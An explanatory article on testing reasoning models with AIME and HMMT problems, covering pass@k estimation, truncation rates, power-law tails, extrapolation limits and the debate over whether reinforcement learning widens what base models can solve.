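# Pass@k curves and truncation rates in testing reasoning models on competition mathematics

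## Testing models on AIME and HMMT by repeated sampling

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers and AI companies often test them on problems from school mathematics contests, because the problems are hard, new ones appear every year, and each has one short answer that a program can check. They often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

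A model given the same problem twice will usually write two different solutions, and one may be right and the other wrong. Evaluators therefore give the model each problem several times, sometimes hundreds of times, and call each attempt a sample. The average share of correct samples is the model's ordinary accuracy, or pass@1. The same samples also give pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k tries, and a plot of pass@k against k is a pass@k curve. The curve never falls, because an extra try can't undo an earlier success. Some samples reach the evaluator's length limit and stop before the model gives an answer. The share of samples that end this way is the truncation rate.

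### The two contests

The Mathematical Association of America runs AIME for students who did very well on its easier AMC exams. AIME is a three-hour exam with 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Students may take only one of the two versions offered each year, AIME I on the main date or AIME II if they could not make it, but evaluators pool both into a set of 30 problems. The questions get harder as the exam goes on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates the first three at 2 on a ten-point difficulty scale, the last two at 6, and the hardest olympiad problems at 9.

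HMMT is a student-run tournament with a February and a November edition. According to HMMT's *Testing Information*, the February edition has three individual tests of ten problems each (algebra, geometry and combinatorics), with problems ranging from mid-AIME to national olympiad level. The November edition is easier. Answers are single values but need not be whole numbers; they can be fractions, roots or expressions in π. HMMT (2025) told contestants in its February brochure to give exact, simplified answers, with fractions in lowest terms.

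Many model tests take these problems from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that runs models on new contests soon after they take place. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, used 30 problems from HMMT February 2025. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, kept 33 from February 2026 after dropping those that asked for a proof or a construction. HMMT's three individual tests have only 30 problems in total, so at least three of the 33 must come from another round.

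New problems matter because old contest problems are on the web with their solutions, and models train on the web. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that AIME 2024 problems were in models' training data. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of the settings that control how much a model reasons, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on its low setting, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about ten tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), too few to include any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026. Removing problems that overlap with training data can leave few from older contests. The evaluation in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) began with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and removed 55 that overlapped with training or validation data, which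 left only two from 2022.

### How a model produces a sample

To generate text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Two settings control how random the draw is. With temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and in the limit as T approaches 0, the model always takes the most likely one. The program then applies top-p, keeping the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and discarding the rest.

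Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 73%, 23% and 4%. The first two now total 96%, so top-p drops the third, and the model picks the first token about 76% of the time and the second about 24%. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so small differences between samples accumulate. One sample might use coordinates and another similar triangles, and they may reach different answers.

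A problem's success rate, the probability that one sample solves it, therefore depends on both the model and its settings. MathArena uses the settings each model's provider recommends.

A handful of samples per problem is enough to measure accuracy, but pass@k curves need far more. To measure accuracy, Balunovic and colleagues drew four samples per problem. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), a paper on training small models to copy larger ones, used eight, as did the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) for its pass@1 results. For pass@k curves, Yang drew between 64 and 256 samples per problem in most comparisons, and measured pass@k directly up to k = 4,096 in one set of experiments.

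### Finding and checking the answer

A sample can be pages long, and a program has to find the answer in it. MathArena prompts the model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that the program can search for. For AIME, the program then only has to compare two whole numbers. HMMT takes more work because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 3/4 and 6/8 or √8 and 2√2. The checker in *Beyond Token Alignment* accepts any equivalent form, which is more lenient than HMMT's own rules for students.

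Models do not always follow the formatting instruction. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the box, however detailed the prompt. They now ask a model to restate any answer that their program cannot read. They also had a second language model judge the answers, and checked by hand the fewer than 1% on which it disagreed with the program. The program in *The Price of Thinking* reads only the last explicit answer and does not look for an earlier one if the last is malformed. A sample with a malformed final answer can therefore get a second chance under the first method but score zero under the second.

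In all of these tests, the program checks only the final answer, so a correct number at the end of a faulty argument earns full marks.

### Output limits and truncated answers

A sample normally ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of its answer. A model that is stuck may not produce one for a very long time, and every token costs money and takes computing time, so evaluators set an output limit on the number of tokens the model may write for one sample, including its reasoning. A sample that reaches the limit is truncated, usually in the middle of the reasoning, with no boxed answer to check.

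Almost everyone counts a truncated sample as wrong. SKT let its model A.X K2 write until it filled its context window, the most text it can handle at once, and graded every answer that reached that limit as incorrect. The scorer in Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a ready-made version of the test on a UK government site, originally crashed when a model ran out of tokens while reasoning and returned nothing. Since a fix in May 2026, it has marked these samples incorrect.

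The truncation rate is the share of sampled answers that are cut off by the token limit. In one of Yang's comparisons, a small model wrote 64 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems under a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 30.6% of the answers, or roughly 19,600, hit the limit before the model finished them. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these from finished answers that were wrong.

Generous limits do not always prevent truncation. Dekoninck and colleagues give each model the longest output that its provider permits, which was 128,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model still often hit that limit on a set of hard contest problems. The cause was a setting, and after they switched to an older parameter, which the provider's software warned against using, the model rarely hit the limit and its score rose. MathArena's reviewers also check for suspiciously short answers,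 because the company that hosts a model may impose its own lower limit.

### Base models and RL-trained models

Most published pass@k curves come in pairs, one for a base model and one for the same model after reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it then attempts many problems with known answers, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The base model is the model before RLVR, but it may already have had other training. In several of Yang's comparisons, it had learned to write long chains of thought by imitating a stronger reasoning model.

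People compare base and RL-trained models because they disagree about whether RL training teaches a model to solve problems that were out of its reach or makes it more reliable at producing solutions it could already find occasionally. In the plot at the centre of the dispute, as Yang describes it, the RL-trained model has the higher pass@k at k = 1, but the base model has overtaken it by k = 256.

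### Pass@k and choosing one answer

Pass@k gives a model credit if any of its k answers is right, as though a perfect checker had picked out the correct one. A contestant submits one answer without seeing the key, so pass@k is not comparable to an exam score.

Majority vote and best-of-k both turn many samples into one answer without using the answer key. With majority vote, the evaluator submits the most common answer. With best-of-k, a judge, which may be the same model or another one, picks the sample it rates highest. Dekoninck and colleagues used a best-of-32 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a baseline on a university proof contest.

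The difference can be large. Suppose a model answers one problem 64 times, giving the right answer 10 times, one particular wrong answer 30 times, and other wrong answers 24 times. Pass@64 counts the problem as solved. Majority vote selects the wrong answer, and best-of-64 succeeds only if the judge can recognise one of the ten good solutions. Pass@k is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that picks from the k samples, because such a method can be right only when at least one sample is right. How close it comes to that bound depends on the vote or the judge.

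Some areas of mathematics have a perfect checker. For example, a program can verify a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, so a user can run the model k times and keep any proof that passes. Users can't check answers to AIME and HMMT problems this way, because only the examiner has the answer key.

### Where the leading models stand

The best models now score close to the maximum on both contests. In MathArena's tests on the 2025 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME and 88.3% on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues put the top 1% of human contestants at 84.4% and 66.8%. A year later, GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both 2026 sets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Beam's developers published in November, gives similar AIME scores for Beam and two competing models.

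| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 99.2% | – | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam | 97.7% | – | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Inkling | 97.1% | – | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 97% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| GPT-5 nano | 76.7% | – | Inspect Evals |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 40.0% | – | Inspect Evals |

The Beam developers list no AIME score for the other five models in their comparison, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. MathArena has retired both contests from its active rankings, so some of the newest models have no MathArena score on them. Dekoninck and colleagues say that the two sets can no longer separate the leading models and are now mainly useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effect of new training methods.

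Pass@k curves are also nearly the same for models that score close to 100% at k = 1. A model that gets 97% there can gain at most three points as k grows. With four samples for each of 30 problems, one sample changes pass@1 by 0.8 points.

Repeated sampling reveals more when success rates vary across problems, which can happen even when the overall score is high. In Epoch AI's tests on the four hardest 2025 AIME problems, the last two of each paper, GPT-5 averaged 69% but solved all four at least once in four tries. On the harder half of HMMT, it averaged 78% and solved 14 of the 15 problems at least once. Epoch AI attributed the AIME shortfall to a lack of reliability, not capability, which assumes that one success in four tries is enough to show capability.

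Hard problems for newer models have to come from elsewhere. In 2025 the MathArena team built Apex, a set of 12 contest problems that four leading models of the time had each failed in all four attempts. The best score on Apex is now 80%.

AIME and HMMT are still hard enough to test smaller models, as the results for the two nano models in the table show. Research on training methods mostly uses small models because they take less compute to train and sample. In *USA*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2026 to test a way of merging separately trained models. Their teacher model has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the public models in Yang's study have between 1.5 and 32 billion and Beam has 501 billion.

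## How a pass@k curve is calculated and what gives it its shape

Pass@k began as a way to test models that write code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and credited the measure to a 2019 paper by Sumith Kulal and colleagues on turning pseudocode into programs. Code suits repeated tries because a programmer can write unit tests, small automatic checks on a program's output, and keep any attempt that passes them all. HumanEval, the test set built for Codex, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one try and 70.2% within 100 tries.

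Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied pass@k to mathematics, calling it "coverage". They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two of Meta's Llama 3 models, on 128 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 128 from MATH (a harder set). They checked samples against an answer key instead of unit tests. On MATH, the smaller model's pass@k rose from 82.9% at k = 100 to 98.4% at k = 10,000. Over the same range, the methods they tried for choosing one answer without the key gained at most about one point, from 40.5% to 41.4%. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, later gave models 640 tries at each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

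### The formula

Take one problem and a model whose success rate on it is p. One try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k for a benchmark is the average of this number over all its problems. The formula assumes that the model starts afresh on each attempt, with the same prompt and settings, so it does not apply to a model that reads its earlier attempts or gets feedback on them.

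Chen and colleagues printed three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark made of only these three would give the following:

| Success rate p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

When p is small, the chance of at least one success passes one half at about k = 0.7/p, which is 140 tries for the hardest of the three problems. With k on a logarithmic scale, each problem adds a small S-shaped step around that point, and the benchmark's curve is the sum of these steps. The rise between k = 10 and k = 100 therefore comes mostly from problems with success rates between about 0.7% and 7%.

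This also explains why models from the same family had curves of much the same shape, shifted sideways, in Brown and colleagues' results. The curves shift this way if a weaker model's success rates are all lower by roughly the same factor, because a hard problem needs ten times as many tries at a tenth of the success rate.

Sampling settings change the success rates and therefore the curve. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100. Higher temperatures give more varied samples, which helps when a single success is enough. Evaluators usually keep one temperature for the whole curve (Yang's and Deng's teams both used 0.6), so the curve may be below the model's best at low or high k.

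### Estimating pass@k from n samples

The true probability p that a single sample solves a given problem is unknown, so the evaluator draws n samples, finds that c of them are correct, and estimates pass@k from n and c. The simplest method is to draw exactly k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1.

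Chen and colleagues drew more samples than that, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100. Their estimate is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Of the C(n, k) groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures, so the estimate for the problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 2 of 16 samples are correct and the evaluator wants pass@4. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the 16 samples, and 1,001 of them include only the 14 failures, so the estimate is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 0.45.

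Substituting c/n for p in the first formula gives 1 − (14/16)^4 = 0.41, which is too low. The substitution amounts to drawing the four samples with replacement, so the same failed sample can come up twice. A group with repeats has fewer different samples and is less likely to include a success.

A small example shows that the error does not average out. Let p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The evaluator sees 0, 1 or 2 successes with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula with c/n gives 0, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625. Counting groups gives 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75.

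Counting groups gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k for any n and p, as long as k is no larger than n. In any group of k independent samples, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all such groups, so its expected value is the same as that of a single group.

The bias from using c/n also shrinks slowly as the number of samples, n, grows. Chen and colleagues found that some remained even when n was more than five times k. A model with 200 samples per problem can therefore look better than an equally good model with 50.

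An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives its variance for one problem as p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. With 64 samples of a problem whose success rate is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.012 at k = 1 and 0.50 at k = 64, about the same as for a coin flip scored 0 or 1. Averaging over many problems reduces the noise, but hard problems still make the right-hand end of the curve uncertain. The curve still looks smooth because a problem's estimates at every k are all calculated from the same count c.

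The n samples must be separate, complete attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of coding agents that mistakenly use the number of unit tests as n and the number of passed tests as c. This gives a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 a pass@5 of 1, although both programs fail. In simulated data, the mistake produced an average score of 0.97 where the correct calculation gave 0.04. Likewise, an AIME solution that tries several values before settling on one is still a single sample.

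### Why accuracy does not determine the curve

Consider two invented models on a benchmark of 30 problems, the size of one year's AIME. Model A has a success rate of 0.9 on 18 of the problems and never solves the other 12. Model B has a success rate of 0.3 on the same 18 and 0.02 on the other 12. Their curves are

- Model A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k)
- Model B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^k) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.98^k)

| k | Model A | Model B |
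|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.487 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.575 |
| 7 | 0.600 | 0.603 |
| 32 | 0.600 | 0.790 |
| 128 | 0.600 | 0.970 |

Model A is nearly three times as accurate, but B overtakes it between k = 6 and k = 7. By k = 4, A has almost certainly solved everything it can solve, so its curve stays flat from there. B's curve keeps climbing because B only starts to solve its 12 hard problems after dozens of tries. A is the better choice for someone who will accept a single answer, and B for someone who can check answers easily and without error. Yang found that the curves of real base and RL-trained models sometimes cross in this way too.

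Pass@1 alone doesn't determine the rest of the curve. A third model with a success rate of 0.54 on all 30 problems would have the same accuracy as A, but its pass@4 would be 0.96, compared with A's 0.60. An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass@k by putting a benchmark's overall accuracy into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which would also give 0.96 for A at k = 4. At a given accuracy, any variation in success rate between problems lowers pass@k for k above 1.

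As k grows, pass@k depends more on problems with low success rates. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, and a larger k puts more of the weight on small values of τ.

### Power-law tails

With 10,000 samples per problem, Brown and colleagues could follow curves much further than earlier work on mathematics had. Some very weak models eventually solved many problems. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on MATH at k = 1 to 57% at k = 10,000. For most models and tasks, the curves roughly fitted a formula in which the logarithm of pass@k is a constant times a power of k. Some curves fitted poorly, including one Llama model's curve on formal proofs.

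Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is odd, because the chance that all k tries at a single problem fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. A power law, in which the unsolved share is proportional to k raised to a negative power, falls far more slowly. They checked the individual problems in the Pythia data and found an exponential decline on each, even though the average over problems followed a power law.

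This happens because of the hardest problems. Suppose a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected unsolved share is then exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% at k = 10, 1% at k = 100 and 0.1% at k = 1,000. A benchmark where every problem has p = 0.5 has the same accuracy, but its expected unsolved share is already 0.1% at k = 10 and below one in a million trillion trillion at k = 100. In the evenly spread benchmark, nearly all of the failures that remain at k = 100 come from problems with success rates of a few percent or less. Each problem's chance of staying unsolved falls exponentially with k, but there are always harder problems whose chance has barely fallen.

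Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share falls as k^(−b) at large k if and only if the density of problems with a success rate p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). With a smaller b, more problems have success rates near zero and the curve takes longer to approach 100%. Their account also covers an exception from an experiment on jailbreaking, where attackers try repeatedly to get a model to answer a harmful request. For one Llama 3 model, the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the curve.

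A benchmark has a limited number of problems, so a power law can describe its pass@k curve only over a certain range of k. At large k, the curve depends on a few problems, sometimes only one. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the samples that Brown and colleagues released, including those of the larger Llama model on 127 GSM8K problems. The model solved one of these problems in 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20% of attempts. At k = 1,000, that one problem accounts for essentially all of the unsolved share, about 0.2%.

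Errors in the answer key also affect the curve at large k. Brown and colleagues report that the larger Llama model never matched the official answer to one GSM8K problem in 10,000 tries, and that the official answer was wrong. On a 30-problem AIME set, one wrong official answer would limit pass@k to 29/30, or about 0.967, for any model that never gave that answer.

### Extending a curve beyond the samples

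The group-counting estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, because there are no groups of k samples to count. To estimate pass@1,000 from 64 samples per problem, an evaluator has to fit a curve and extend it.

Researchers commonly predict pass rates at large k by fitting a straight line to the curve at small k on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues found that this works badly. When they tested it against 10,000 real samples per problem, it often predicted pass rates above 100%. One reason is that the left part of the curve reflects moderately hard problems, while the right end depends on very hard ones, so a line fitted to small k can have the wrong slope for large k.

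Small samples can't distinguish between low success rates. If a model's success rate on a problem is p = 0.001, it will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time. If p = 0.00001, it will do so 99.7% of the time. A result of 0 out of 256 is consistent with any rate up to about 1.2% at the usual 95% level. But at k = 4,096, Yang calculates, the chance of at least one success is 98% for p = 0.001 and 4% for p = 0.00001.

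On a benchmark of only 30 problems, a model might solve 27 easily and fail the other three in all 256 tries. Its pass@4,096 could then be 0.998 if its chance p of solving each of those three in one try is 0.001, or 0.904 if p is 0.00001. Deng and colleagues list the problems a model fails in all k tries as a practical measure of its limits, but a problem with p = 0.001 would still be on that list more than half the time after 640 tries.

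Adding more problems does not remove the difficulty. Suppose we draw one sample per problem from a huge set of problems, and half of the samples are correct. Every problem might have p = 0.5, or half might have p = 1 and half p = 0. The data would look the same in both cases, but pass@2 is 0.75 in the first and 0.50 in the second. A second sample per problem would distinguish the two cases.

Singh and Singh prove the general version, treating the problems as random draws from a large pool and using only the number of successes on each. With n samples per problem, these counts determine pass@k for every k up to n. Except in special cases, the counts are consistent with a range of pass@k values for k above n, no matter how many problems the evaluator adds.

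The range can be wide. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, pass@1,000 is 93.3% based on the 10,000 samples. Singh and Singh calculated the range of values that would be possible with fewer samples per problem, even if the counts were known perfectly. It ran from 83.2% to 99.9% with 16 samples but only from 93.2% to 93.4% with 64, so extending a curve is sometimes safe in principle. A real evaluation, though, has noisy counts from a limited number of problems. In simulations with 128 problems and 16 samples each, a deliberately cautious 95% interval typically ran from 58% to nearly 100%.

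Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming that the success rates follow a particular type of distribution. Kazdan and colleagues assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. They fit it to the counts and calculate pass@k from the result. They also take more samples on the problems with the fewest successes so far, since the difference between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 has almost no effect at large k. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from the older methods. They acknowledge that even unlimited sampling would not guarantee an accurate forecast, because a benchmark's real success rates may not follow a beta distribution.

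On GSM8K, Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to 64-sample counts for the larger Llama model. It predicted that only 0.001% would remain unsolved at k = 1,000, but the actual figure is about 0.2%, some 200 times as much. The smooth curve, fitted to 126 fairly easy problems, didn't account for one very hard one. On MATH the forecasts of the unsolved share were too high. The forecast for the smaller model was 8.7%, while the samples indicated 6.6%.

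Yang tested such forecasts on the difference in pass@k between a trained model and its base, the quantity that matters most in the dispute over reinforcement learning. He fitted a more flexible statistical model to 256 samples per problem on 3,000 problems, recorded its predictions for five trained models, and then drew 4,096 new samples for each of the 700 hardest problems. All the measured differences fell within the 90% forecast intervals. But at k = 4,096 those intervals were about six percentage points wide, while the differences were under one point. For two of the five models, the central forecast had the wrong sign.

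## The view that pass@k at large k shows what a model can solve

Many researchers treat pass@k at large k as the limit of a model's ability. In this view, pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@256 or pass@1,024 measures how many it can solve at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where they used it to argue that RLVR makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

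They argue that average accuracy hides what a model can do on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries. An evaluator who draws four samples will see only failures 96% of the time and record the same zero as for a problem the model never solves. With 256 samples, the chance of at least one correct solution rises to 92%. If that solution is valid, the model can evidently write one, though rarely. Majority vote and best-of-k can miss that one correct sample, so Yue and colleagues treat them as methods for practical use, not as measures of what a model can solve.

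On their project page (2025), Yue and colleagues answer the objection that a random typist would also solve every problem eventually. A model chooses from about 30,000 tokens at each step, and a solution runs to more than 200 tokens, so random typing would produce any particular solution less than once in 10^895 tries. A model that produces a valid solution within 128 or 1,024 tries must already be strongly biased toward correct reasoning. In this view, the boundary therefore separates what a model solves within a practical number of tries from what it doesn't.

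That boundary matters for training because RLVR can only reinforce correct solutions that the model produces. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 or 100,000 tries, Yue and colleagues expect training to find the solution after millions of samples. If the rate is one in ten billion, training almost certainly won't find it. Deng and colleagues likewise treat a model's boundary as the limit of what RLVR can teach it.

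### Base models against their RL-trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with public versions trained with reinforcement learning (RL) by the SimpleRLZoo project. The project's developers had trained the models on problems from GSM8K and MATH with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and had rewarded only correct answers, not good formatting. Yue and colleagues also included two RL-trained models that do well on AIME 2024, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B.

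The mathematics benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), Minerva, Olympiad, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The team used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and an output limit of 16,384 tokens. They drew 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

Base models usually get a few worked examples in the prompt to show them the answer format. Yue and colleagues left these out so that the base and trained models had the same prompt, and the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Part of the base models' deficit at k = 1 therefore comes from failing to present answers properly. This supports the argument that pass@1 understates what base models can do, but it also makes the gap at k = 1 a poor measure of how much mathematics the trained models learned in training.

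The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but ended up behind. The team saw the same pattern on programming benchmarks and on mathematics problems with pictures. In a later conference talk, they said the conclusion also held in a preliminary experiment on Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely with RLVR.

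The team also compared which problems each model had solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. But four problems are not many, and if the two models were equally good, all four would favor the same model about one time in eight. On a block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

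Deng and colleagues compared a base model, a version trained on a stronger model's solutions, and that second version after RL training, giving each model 640 tries at each of 60 AIME problems. For any two of the models, each solved at least one problem that the other didn't. This fits badly with the idea that an RL-trained model can solve only what its base model already could. Some of the differences could be chance, though, since a problem that a model solves once in 640 tries could easily go unsolved in the next 640.

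### What happens to pass@256 during training

To see how the boundary changed during training, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from Omni-MATH, and on MATH500. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
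|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@256 fell steadily, even on the training problems, where it dropped by about three points while accuracy quadrupled. On the test problems, it dropped by 5.2 points, or roughly 43 problems.

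The later rows may partly reflect overtraining. Each step used 128 problems, so the model saw its 2,000 training problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 300 and 450, accuracy rose 8.9 points on the training problems but only 1.2 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell fastest. A larger training set might have delayed the decline.

The team ran the same experiment with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the results give less support to the claim that RL training shrinks a model's range. At k = 256, three of the trained models were ahead of the base model on the test problems and three were behind, all by at most 2.1 points. On MATH500, all six were ahead, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. The project page describes base models catching up on every benchmark "without exception", but these figures don't support that at k = 256.

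The evidence is much stronger for a weaker claim, that nearly all of the visible gain from training was on problems the base model could already solve with enough tries. After 150 steps of GRPO, the trained model led the base model on MATH500 by 40 points at k = 1 and by one point at k = 256. On the test problems, a 15-point lead became a deficit of less than one point. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models were far from solving all of those problems at the first attempt. On the test problems, every algorithm's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

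Drawing 32 samples per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model as k increased. Adding a penalty for diverging from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Some training does raise pass@k at large k, so the measure does not simply favour untrained models. In one comparison in the paper, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on solutions the stronger model had written, stayed well above its base model along the entire curve. Deng and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k on AIME, while further RL training did not.

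### Checking the rare successes by hand

The view depends on the rare correct answers coming from valid solutions. AIME has only a thousand possible answers, so a model given 1,024 tries can be right by luck, and Yue and colleagues concede on their project page that this makes pass@1024 noisy. They reply that models almost never pass unit tests by guessing, yet the programming curves look the same. They add that many MATH500 answers are roots, fractions or formulas that would be hard to guess, and that they read some of the solutions themselves.

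For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer each problem many times without reasoning, and dropped the problem if the model was right occasionally but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. They kept problems it usually got right, since these were probably just easy. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems still showed a similar pattern.

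They then read every sample that reached the correct answer on problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had seven such problems. One was ambiguous because the solution skipped steps, and five of the other six had at least one sample with valid reasoning. The RL-trained model had six such problems, and four of them had a valid solution.

This is enough to dismiss the idea that the base model's rare successes are nearly all luck, but it can't show much more. If the six problems were a random draw from all the contest problems that the base model rarely solves, five valid out of six would fit a true share anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. For the RL-trained model, the range is 22% to 96%. A difference of one problem between the two models is too small to show which of them guesses more. At large k, an AIME curve depends largely on rarely solved problems, so a few invalid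 solutions could change which model is ahead.

The same check on GSM8K covered more problems, 25 that each model rarely solved. The team found a valid solution for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the RL-trained model's. However, these are grade-school problems, and valid reasoning is easier to produce on them than on AIME. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, which revisits the pass@k experiments, reaches the opposite conclusion, that RLVR can extend the boundary.

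Yue and colleagues also use perplexity to argue that the RL-trained model's solutions were already available to the base model. A text has low perplexity under a model when the model gives its tokens high probability on average. Under the base model, the RL-trained model's solutions had perplexity about as low as the base model's own most likely solutions. But the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model. Perplexity also averages over the whole text, so it can stay low even if a solution with hundreds of routine tokens depends on one idea that the base model would almost never produce.

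The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025. The selection committee's published comments accept the conclusion in full and call it an important negative finding (NeurIPS, 2025). The paper's project page is more cautious. It states that the paper does not claim RL can never take a model beyond its base, and that larger models and more training data might change the result.

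### "Solved at least once" as a test of leading models

Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to the strongest models, with far fewer tries. It concluded that GPT-5 can solve the hardest AIME 2025 problems based on at least one success in four runs. Guessing is unlikely to explain these successes, since four blind guesses at an AIME answer would succeed 0.4% of the time. The sample of problems was small, so Epoch AI added the harder half of HMMT. GPT-5 solved all but one of those problems at least once, and other models, including the smaller GPT-5 mini, solved the remaining one.

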